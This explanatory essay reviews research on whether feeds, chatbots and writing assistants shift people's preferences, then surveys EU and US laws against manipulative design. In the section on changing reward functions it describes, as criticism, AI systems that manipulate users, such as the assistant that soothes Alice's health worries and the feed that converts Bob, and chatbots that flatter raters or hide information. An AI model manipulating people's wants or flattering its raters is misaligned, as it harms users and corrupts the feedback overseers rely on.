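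The algorithm also affected whom people followed. Of those who switched to it, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why turning the algorithm off has so little effect, since people who follow an activist keep seeing that activist's posts even in a chronological feed. In the smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, people who had been moved to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds.

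Following an account is a choice, but continuing to follow it takes no further decision, and many people seldom review their lists. A lasting follow may therefore reflect inertia more than a lasting want. The researchers also didn't turn the algorithm on for anyone and later turn it off again, so their inference that its influence persists rests partly on a different group, who had been using it before the study. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may respond differently to the algorithm, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge.

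### Slanting the recommendations

A feed could also change people by recommending more and more of what they have just watched. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this on an imitation of YouTube, with 8,883 people across four studies. In the first three, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four recommendations. A balanced menu had two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted one had three that agreed with the previous video and one that didn't.

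The slanted menus changed what people watched. Conservative videos made up 12 percentage points more of what conservatives watched with slanted menus than with balanced ones, and liberal videos made up 6 points more of what liberals watched. But people picking at random would also have watched about 12 points more from the favoured side, because the slanted menus contained more of it. The difference in the menus is therefore enough to explain the difference in viewing.

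The slant had little effect on opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most differences were indistinguishable from zero, though two groups in one of the studies moved by 0.03 and 0.05. In the fourth study, people watched fixed sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme, and the researchers again found no substantial effect. The opening video mattered more. Political moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with somewhat different opinions from those who started with a liberal one, so the method could detect a change.

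People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. That is long for a persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues found that comparable studies in one leading journal had a median exposure of 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is very little compared with years of daily use, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure, or on small groups who are especially susceptible.

### When the feed changes instead of the user

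In the spring of 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform ran a campaign in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random group of users, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night viewing, but it rose by 14.75 per cent in the treated group. Eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's late-night viewing was still 3.6 per cent above the control group's.

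Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the feed. The system had previously shown some people little celebrity content, so it had little evidence that they would like it. The clips supplied that evidence, and the system began to recommend more games, anime, sport and similar entertainment. The categories it promoted tended to be ones celebrity fans already watched. People also became more likely to watch what the feed offered, but this increase was spread across nearly all categories, with no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been concentrated there.

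This experiment meets one condition that most of the others don't, since the change outlasted the campaign. But the options changed too, and the users may have liked such entertainment all along. In that case, the system got better at finding their preferences and didn't alter them. Habit may also have played a part. The researchers point out that it wouldn't explain why the feed shifted towards new categories, but it could help explain why people who had stayed up late for a week kept doing so.

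The size of the effect is also surprising for clips lasting under thirty seconds. Only 18 per cent of the treated group saw one, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the clips caused the whole difference in late-night use between the groups, they increased it by about 93 per cent among people who saw one because of the campaign. It would be good to see the result repeated on another platform.

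Netflix's test was bigger but provides less evidence about what people want. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender from the start of the test, while the other got every improvement Netflix made during it. The improved system increased total viewing and made people rely more on recommendations. It also moved viewing away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure ones.

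This is evidence against one version of the narrowing argument, which holds that better recommenders push everyone towards the same few hits. It doesn't show whether anyone's taste changed. Both groups saw recommendations, though different ones, and the researchers' model assumes that a recommendation makes a title easier to find and choose without changing how much the viewer would enjoy it. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the test, and the company has an interest in showing that its recommendations match people's tastes.

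### Why the results differ

None of these experiments meets every condition of the test. In those where everyone answered the same questions, they mostly did so during the treatment or just after it. The one experiment that followed people for weeks couldn't hold the options constant.

| Experiment | Treatment | Same options for both groups? | Time of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first, 3 months | Yes, in surveys | During the study | No significant change in attitudes |
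| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts, 3 months | Yes, in surveys | During the treatment | No measurable change in attitudes |
| Kalra | Random posts, 1 month | Only in the survey | At the end | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off, 7 weeks | Yes, in surveys | Before people left their assigned feed | Opinions moved when it was turned on |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted menus, 23 minutes | Only in surveys | Straight after viewing | Little change in opinions |
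| Luo and colleagues | Promoted clips, 1 week | No | Up to 8 weeks later | More late-night viewing |
| Aridor and colleagues | Improved recommender, 60 days | No | During the test | More viewing of mid-popular titles |

The X and Meta results conflict less than they seem to. When Gauthier and colleagues turned the algorithm off, they found no effect, as the Meta researchers had. Turning it on changed people's opinions about current issues, but not which party they identified with or how they felt about the other one. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such opinions may shift faster than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

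The treatments also pushed people in different ways. X's algorithm showed conservative posts more often to users of both parties, so it could move the average opinion in one direction. Nyhan and colleagues showed liberals less content from liberals and conservatives less content from conservatives. About 7 per cent of the posts the median American user saw on Facebook were political, compared with about half the posts in participants' algorithmic feeds on X in 2023.

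Chance may explain part of the difference, because the main X result is based on about 1,200 people. The effect could be somewhat smaller or larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Together, the experiments support the view that a feed can shift some opinions within weeks, but not the stronger claim that recommendations quickly remake what most people want.

### Chatbots and writing assistants

A chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one, which a feed can't do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Conversations changed people's opinions more than a written message did. Roughly 40 per cent of the initial effect remained a month later, which is better evidence of persistence than the feed experiments provide.

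These trials measured how much people agreed with political statements, and much of the effect seems to have come from information. Models were most persuasive when they gave many facts and pieces of evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The people in these trials may have changed only their beliefs and still want what they wanted before, like the commuter who switches to the train when she hears that the road is closed.

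Voting comes closer to a preference in the strict sense, since people rank the same candidates before and after being persuaded. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which would have changed few of their votes. These chatbots, too, relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of it inaccurate, so the voters may have changed their minds about the candidates without changing what they wanted from a president.

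Writing assistants work less openly, by suggesting how to finish a sentence. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with 2,582 people in two experiments. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an assistant offered suggestions that favoured one side. A survey after the task found that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most hadn't noticed the bias. Warning them about it before or after the task didn't reduce the effect.

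The same suggestions had less influence when people only read them, so the information in them can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people who have just written an argument begin to think of it as their own. That would be closer to shaping a preference than supplying a fact is, but a survey taken right after the writing can't show whether the new attitude lasts a week. These trials also didn't test everyday wants, such as whether someone who has asked a chatbot for shopping advice for a year comes to like different things.

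### What short trials cannot detect

Changes too small for a trial to detect can still add up. If a feed moved its users' preferences in one direction by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the shift after three months would be 0.03, about the size of the differences that Nyhan and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. After five years it would be 0.6, and the average user would be further in that direction than about 73 per cent of people who had never used the feed. Nobody has shown that effects accumulate like this, and they may level off or fade instead. Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect of their treatment didn't vary with how long people had been on Facebook. This is weak evidence against a slow build-up, because people who joined early may differ from those who joined later.

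Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. If a feed made one user in a thousand obsessed with gambling and did not affect anyone else, a survey of 5,000 users would include about five of the people affected. A platform with 400 million users would have 400,000 of them.

Changes that affect a whole population are even harder to measure, because a randomised trial detects only the difference between its two groups. If short videos have made everyone less willing to sit through a two-hour film, both groups will have changed before the trial begins, and the comparison will not show it. People who never use the apps may be affected as well, because their friends use them and because film studios adapt to the new taste. The sleep-reminder experiment had a small version of this problem. Its recommender learned from all its users, so what it learned from the treated group may also have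 altered the control group's feeds, which would make the measured effect too small.

Researchers can compare countries or age groups that took up a platform at different times, but those groups differ in many ways besides their feeds. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for trials with new users. New users are probably the closest remaining thing to an uninfluenced comparison group, though by the time they open their first account, recommendation algorithms will already have influenced their friends' tastes and some of the music they hear.

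## Which changes in preference are acceptable

Even a perfect measurement of how an algorithm changed someone's wants would not show whether the change was acceptable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food, so the assistant has to disobey one of her two instructions.

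The case is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. She approves of how the assistant influenced her, but the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

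### Reward functions that can change

Engineers often describe a machine's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the situation, and a reward function that scores the results. The machine looks for the policy (a plan for what to do in every situation) with the highest expected total score.

In Carroll and colleagues' version, a person has a different reward function for each state of mind, and the machine's actions can change that state of mind as well as the situation. For example, a delivered burger might score badly by what Alice wanted in January but well by what she wants in June. A state of mind here includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because the methods engineers use to learn what people want tend to mix the three together. Some of the examples below are therefore partly about beliefs.

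If one policy scores highest by every reward function the person could come to have, the machine can follow it. If no policy does, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, because somebody has to decide which reward function counts. Treating the person's state of mind as part of the situation formally restores a single reward function, but somebody would still have to decide how that function scores changing the person's state of mind.

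By their definition, a machine influences someone if the person's wants develop differently than they would have if the machine had done nothing. This includes side effects, even if the machine's training did not reward them.

### A feed that converts Bob

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his original state of mind when the system stops. The original Bob never wants to see this material, even at times when he might have come to believe it. The converted Bob always wants to see it, even at times when he might have stopped believing it. The scores for a single step are:

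| Action | By Bob's original wants | By his converted wants |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the judging:

| Wants used to judge | Show them every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's wants at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = +30 |
| Bob's original wants throughout | −300 | +30 |
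| Bob's converted wants throughout | +300 | −300 |

A system that scores each step by what Bob wants at that step will convert him, because it loses 100 points on the first step, when Bob's original preferences still apply, and gains 100 on every later one. If it planned only two steps ahead, converting him would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, so it would leave him alone. The outrage feed follows the same pattern, losing clicks until its user acquires a taste for outrage.

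Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a machine can permanently change what a person wants. If the changed person would be easier to please in the long run, a machine that tries to satisfy whatever the person wants at each moment will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

The disagreement between the original and the converted Bob requires only that they rank the actions in opposite orders, so it doesn't depend on adding up their scores. There are good reasons to distrust those sums. One might object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, his original self should score the first showing at −1,000, so that converting him no longer gives the higher total. But converting him would give the higher total again in any plan of 13 steps or more, so the original Bob would have to keep increasing the penalty as the plans got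 longer. The converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no point at which it would stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point is worth the same to both Bobs, which is contested.

### The same numbers with a different story

Most people will probably side with the original Bob. To test whether machines should, as a general rule, trust preferences they haven't yet influenced, Carroll and colleagues change the story but keep the numbers. Diana is on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once a nudge has given her energy, she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. She now wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she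 knows she won't like it at the time.

The scores and the effects of the actions are identical in the two cases, so a rule based only on these can't protect the original Bob from his feed without also leaving Diana on the sofa. Someone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana can't express that view in such a rule. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest. Their argument requires only that the right answers could differ between the two cases.

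They accept that a fuller description could distinguish the cases. Conspiracy theories tend to be false, for instance, and Diana may have signed up for the trainer. But the designers of a general-purpose system would have to work out which facts of this kind matter for everything it might influence, from people's hobbies and holidays to how they vote.

### Eight ways to judge a change

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which are rules for deciding whose scores a machine should try to maximise.

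| Objective | How it judges | Appeal | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's wants at each moment | The person living through a moment is the one who judges it | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final | By the wants the person ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Changing the person also changes the judge |
| Initial | By the wants the person started with | The machine seems to have no reason to change anyone | It can lock those wants in, or pursue them after the person has come to hate the result |
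| Natural shifts | By the wants the person would have had without the machine | It leaves room for ordinary growth | The machine can't help people improve on that growth, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | By current wants, but wants must develop as they would have without the machine | It rules out influence completely | It rules out good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
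| Myopic | By current wants, one step at a time | The machine gains nothing from long-term schemes | Quick tricks still pay, and the machine is less capable |
| Privileged | By one set of wants that somebody has picked as correct | It works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose |
| Unanimity | Every version of the person must do at least as well as under inaction | No version of the person loses | It often permits only inaction |

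Some current training methods roughly resemble these rules. A recommender trained for long-run engagement counts each click as it happens, which is close to the real-time rule. People rate a chatbot's answers after reading them, which is closer to the final rule. A chatbot can therefore score well by flattering its raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The final rule is also the quickest to convert Bob. It favours conversion even in a one-step plan, because it counts only the converted Bob's verdict.

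The results of judging by initial wants depend heavily on when the machine learns those wants, even though this approach looks safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will try to revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because he may simply repeat that he wants more. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm by reinforcing unhealthy patterns of thought that a patient endorsed at the first session.

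The initial rule can also go wrong for someone whose initial ambition is respectable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial wants will get him writing and keep him at it, however unhappy he becomes. It also changes what he wants, although the rule was meant to give it no reason to change anyone's preferences.

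This is less obviously a mistake than in Bob's case. Derek never expected poetry to make him happy, and he wanted it anyway. But he probably wouldn't have asked for an assistant that never let him stop. A good friend might encourage him to try poetry, then drop the subject once he found he hated it. The initial rule doesn't allow for that, because nothing Derek learns later can change the assistant's goal. The natural-shifts rule gives the same result, since without the assistant he would have kept his ambition and never found out what the life was like. Under the real-time rule, the assistant wouldn't encourage him even once.

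Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a scheme that takes months, but it can still promote clickbait, which works immediately. Readers eventually lose trust in a site that misleads them, and YouTube experimented with longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. But longer planning can also make it worthwhile to get people addicted.

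The privileged rule covers any proposal that treats one set of wants as the right one, including the wants a person would have if fully informed. It works well for Bob and Diana if somebody picks the wants of the original Bob and the energetic Diana. But the rule includes no way to choose which wants are right, and if somebody picks Derek's ambition, he still becomes an unhappy poet.

### When every version of a person must approve

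Carroll and colleagues devised the unanimity rule, which avoids choosing between the versions of a person. A machine may follow a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, the machine picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off.

In Bob's case, this leaves inaction as the system's only option. The original Bob scores three steps of inaction at +30, and a single showing of conspiracy theories would reduce that to −80, so he vetoes it. The converted Bob would much rather see them, but his support can't overcome a veto. Inaction always passes because the rule only compares it with itself. The rule also forbids the assistant to encourage Derek and the trainer to nudge Diana.

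Some of these vetoes belong to versions of a person that may never exist. The converted Bob gets a say only because the system could create him. The more ways a machine could change someone, the more versions of that person have to approve, so a more capable machine can have fewer permitted actions. For example, a reading tutor that could put a child off books for life would need the approval of the version of the child who dislikes books.

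Unanimous approval doesn't guarantee that an influence is harmless, either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. A machine can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie thinks two units better than one, so the rule allows this. None of them counts the added anxiety as a harm, because each judges the outcome with his own level of worry held fixed. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

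They conclude that designers have to trade off two risks. A machine that acts only when the benefit is indisputable may do very little, while one that does more will depend on someone's contestable judgement about which influences are acceptable. Where no action would satisfy every version of a person, they suggest asking whether the system should exist at all. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

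### Preferences about how to change

Ashton and Franklin think a system also needs to know people's meta-preferences, meaning how they want their preferences to change. Some people welcome the changes that a recommender causes, and causal analysis can't distinguish those changes from unwelcome ones. They criticise earlier work that treated a shift in preferences as natural if random recommendations would also have produced it. By that definition, if a man wants to get into jazz and his feed helps him do it, the change is unnatural even though he wanted it.

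Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, which she may not want to lose. Ashton and Franklin distinguish this kind of second-order desire from a wish about one's future preferences. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on so many dishes.

On this view, it can also be wrong for a system to prevent a change. If a recipe app never offers mushrooms to someone who has rejected them before, it may keep that person from getting over a dislike they would rather not have.

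Bob and Diana have identical scores, but their meta-preferences can distinguish them. Bob presumably doesn't wish to become a conspiracy theorist, whereas Diana may well wish she exercised more, even when she is too tired to want a nudge. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't express such wishes directly and say that adding them could be useful.

Alice is a harder case, because her original instruction was a meta-preference about her later requests. If she craves a burger one evening but still wishes she didn't, the assistant has a reason to hold her to the instruction, or at least to remind her of it. But if she has decided after six months that dieting makes her miserable, her meta-preference has changed too, and the earlier and later Alice disagree about what she should want as well as what she should eat. Ashton and Franklin allow for preferences about meta-preferences,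 and so on without limit, but the earlier and later Alice could disagree at every level.

This test's main attraction is that it lets people set the standard for themselves, but somebody still has to decide when to ask them. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. A system might also shape meta-preferences, and the assistant that soothed Alice's worries may have shaped hers.

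One safeguard would be to record people's meta-preferences before they start using a system. A binding record would bring back lock-in, so the record could at most prompt the system to ask what had changed. Ashton and Franklin suggest a similar check on ordinary preferences. A film service that has inferred that someone likes 1970s musicals could tell her so and, if she disagrees, treat the evidence as an anomaly.

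### Limits on the size and speed of influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats influence as natural and unavoidable, and proposes to limit it. The paper sketches a system that tries to improve a person's well-being under five constraints. One of these, bounded influence, restricts how far and how fast the system may shift the person's preferences.

The limit applies to the gap between how the person's preferences would be expected to develop with the system and how they would develop under some baseline. The system has to keep the gap at each step below one threshold and the sum of the gaps over all steps below another.

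Kanwal and Tran intend their limit on the gap between a preference and its baseline to control the speed of change. To do that, the limit would have to apply to how much the gap grows from one step to the next. Suppose a woman's liking for horror films would stay at 40 on a 100-point scale under the baseline. One feed raises it to 50 in the first week and keeps it there for ten weeks. Another raises it by one point a week, so it reaches 50 in the tenth. The gap never exceeds 10 points with either feed, so a limit of 10 at each step would allow both.

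The sum of the gaps does distinguish the two feeds, at 100 for the sudden change and 55 for the gradual one. But it also penalises a change more the longer it lasts. A one-point change that persisted for a year would add 52 points, while a ten-point craving that disappeared after a week would add only 10. By this measure, a teacher who left a pupil slightly fonder of reading for life would score worse than an app that gave him a brief obsession. Averages can also hide influence. If a feed is equally likely to push someone far left or far right, the expected shift is zero. A different measure of distance could fix that.

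Choosing the baseline is a more basic difficulty. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the context. It may be minimal intervention in some cases, but for an educational system it may be a human tutor. They also accept that comparing a system with no intervention isn't enough when someone's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. For example, an app that had no effect on a gambling addict's habit would stay well within the limit.

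They let others choose the baseline and the size of the limits, which leaves those people a lot of freedom. A company could compare its feed with a rival's, or measure each year's change from its users' preferences at the end of the previous year. An allowance of five points a year would then permit a shift of fifty points in a decade. Even an honest company would struggle to find an uninfluenced group to compare its users with.

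Bounded influence can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if both change by the same amount, but another of the five constraints may. It forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want. Promoting conspiracy theories would usually break this rule, but a nudge to exercise doesn't have to. The rule would also stop an assistant from reassuring Alice that her diet was fine. Somebody still has to decide what counts as an error, and Kanwal and Tran urge caution where reliable evidence is limited.

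They also require that people don't reject what happened when they look back. On its own, this requirement has the same weakness as judging by final wants, because the converted Bob would look back with approval. Under the remaining constraints, a system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and should preserve their options when it is unsure what they want. The constraints work better together, but each adds a limit or measurement that somebody has to choose.

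### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge each machine by the standards of its role instead of by its users' preferences. They see some promise in serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but only when preferences change because people have learned something. Preferences also drift, adapt to bad circumstances, or change because people deliberately adopt a new way of life. The later preferences may then be no better informed than the earlier ones.

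A person's role already settles many questions about how they may influence others. A good piano teacher, for example, changes what her pupils enjoy, and hardly anyone objects. She does it openly, mostly sticks to music and expects some pupils to develop tastes she doesn't share. If she used the lessons to recruit them to her political party, their parents would complain, and the complaint would stand even if the pupils were delighted and their opinions had moved only slightly.

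Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the role of a good assistant in the most detail. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the best answer. It lets people's values grow without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects others, so it might try to dissuade a user who wanted to hurt someone in anger. It would still learn each user's preferences, but separately from learning what good assistance requires.

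A good assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request, ask whether she still stands by it and then do as she says. A waiter would just bring the burger, and a dietician she had hired might argue with her first. All three could be acting well, because she has given them different jobs. But people use the same chatbot as a tutor, a shopping adviser and a friend, so it may be unclear which job it is doing when Alice asks for a burger.

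Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant lets people's values change through "normatively acceptable" kinds of exploration and reflection, but somebody still has to decide which kinds are acceptable. Teaching and medicine have long-established customs and professional rules to help with this, while AI assistants are too new to have many of either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate a limited set of rules. This should be easier than adding up everything that everybody wants, and the rules could give some people more say than others. Copyright holders, for example, might have a veto over a chatbot that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy the chatbot. It is less clear what would make such an agreement fair. It might be enough for everyone to gain from a fair starting position, or people might also need to give each other reasons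 they could reasonably accept. Developers would also have commercial interests in the negotiation.

A machine could influence the norms of its role too. Developers already train chatbots on people's judgements of whether answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see as a way of teaching chatbots the norms of their role. If these people have become used to flattery, they may count it as part of being helpful, and the next chatbot will learn to flatter. But a role's norms are probably harder for a machine to shift than one user's wants, because many people share them, including some who never use the machine, such as a mother who objects when her son's tutoring app starts trying to sell him trainers.

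## Laws against manipulative and addictive design

Legislators can ban practices that hardly anyone defends, such as fake notifications that lure people back to an app, without a complete theory of acceptable influence. They can leave harder cases to regulators and courts. By December 2026, the European Union had two laws in force that restrict manipulation by software and was considering a third. Some American states had passed laws to keep addictive feeds away from children.

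| Law | Whom it binds | Main rule on influence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | No manipulative AI that causes significant harm | Ban in force since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | No deceptive interfaces, and the largest platforms must reduce risks from their own design | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta |
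| EU Digital Fairness Act | Any business that sells to EU consumers | No manipulative interfaces, and an off switch for addictive features | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |
| California's SB 976 | Social media companies | No addictive feeds for minors without a parent's consent | Passed in 2024, largely upheld on appeal in 2025 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Social media companies | No addictive feeds for minors without a parent's consent | Passed in 2024, takes effect 180 days after the state issues final rules |

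### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its ban on manipulation applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
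4. The result is significant harm to that person or others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Suppose a betting company's chatbot falsely tells a lonely man that a bet is almost certain to win, and he stakes his rent on it. This case probably meets all four conditions. If he stakes only five euros, it doesn't, because the harm is too small. A video app whose autoplay keeps a woman up for an extra half-hour probably doesn't meet them either, since autoplay is neither hidden nor deceptive and one tired morning isn't significant harm.

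A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to distort people's behaviour if the system had that effect. But the first condition mentions purposeful manipulation, and it's unclear what counts as a purpose when an algorithm has learned by trial and error that outrage keeps people online. The Act's introductory notes add that ordinary advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself if it complies with other laws.

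The same article bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Franklin and colleagues object that the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. If a feed turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist over a year and he never does anything harmful, the ban doesn't cover the feed, even though his wants have changed. A rule about behaviour could still catch some of these cases indirectly, since new wants usually lead to new decisions. The third condition makes that difficult, because after a year of gradual influence it is hard to establish what Bob would have decided without it. Researchers have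 struggled to detect such changes even with thousands of volunteers and a comparison group, which a regulator with one complaint would not have.

Franklin and colleagues seem right about the gap, but it's hard to see how a simple ban could close it. A law against changing people's preferences would also apply to piano teachers unless it included a test for acceptable changes, and any such test would be open to dispute.

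### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act deals more directly with the design of feeds. It forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate people through their interfaces. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this ban leaves out practices that EU consumer and data-protection law already covers. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks that their design creates, including risks to mental health. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things about someone.

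In February 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced preliminary findings that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks of addictive design. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok already had screen-time tools, but the Commission thought people could dismiss them too easily. It suggested that TikTok phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommendation system. TikTok called the findings false and said it would fight them.

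The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in July and another set against TikTok in November. A company can then examine the evidence, reply and offer changes. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

These duties should be easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban, because the Commission doesn't need to show that a particular user took a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. But it has to rely on patterns of use, which can have more than one explanation. A teenager who opens TikTok at one in the morning may be unable to stop, or may be choosing to stay up late on holiday. It's also uncertain how well the remedies would work. On one Chinese video platform, bedtime reminders shown as clips in the feed increased late-night viewing. A break that stops the feed might work better.

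### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. That law dates from 2005, before the attention economy, and each member state applies it through its own legislation. The new rules would apply directly in all 27 countries. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) calls the Act's name a misnomer because the rules would also cover offline trade.

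The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. These fines are tied to a separate reform of enforcement (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*).

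The proposal's general ban would forbid businesses from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles the Digital Services Act's, but the ban would apply to every business with a website or app. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm.

A proposed change to a definition would allow these rules to cover feeds. EU consumer law protects "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. According to Sibony and colleagues, the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is also a transactional decision. An app could therefore break the law by tricking someone into watching for another hour, even if she spends no money. But the rule would still protect only her decisions, so an app that slowly gave her a taste for outrage would not obviously break it.

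An annex lists ten deceptive designs, often called dark patterns, that would be illegal in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of saying no. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds false claims that stock is running low and pre-ticked extras. Much of this may already be illegal, but a list would spare regulators from having to argue in each case how a design affects the average customer.

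The Commission could add new designs to the list without a new law from Parliament. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and would extend it to the banned practices that occur offline. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal dispute over it, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

Technology companies have objected to both the list and the wider project. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, presents the trade association CCIA Europe's argument that the EU should enforce its current laws before writing more. CCIA Europe also warns that a ban on repeated prompts could catch reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. A security exception could solve that problem. The complaint about enforcement is more serious, and some supporters of the proposal share it. Kitson (2026), in *EU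 to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, cites an official figure that 97 per cent of popular platforms use dark patterns, although EU law has long prohibited many of them. The rules may be too vague, or nobody may be enforcing them, and a new list would help only with the vagueness.

### Profiling, advertising and prices

The proposal would stop businesses from using profiling to target advertisements at anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. It would also ban targeting based on especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. The Digital Services Act already imposes similar limits on online platforms, so the largest change would be extending them to other businesses.

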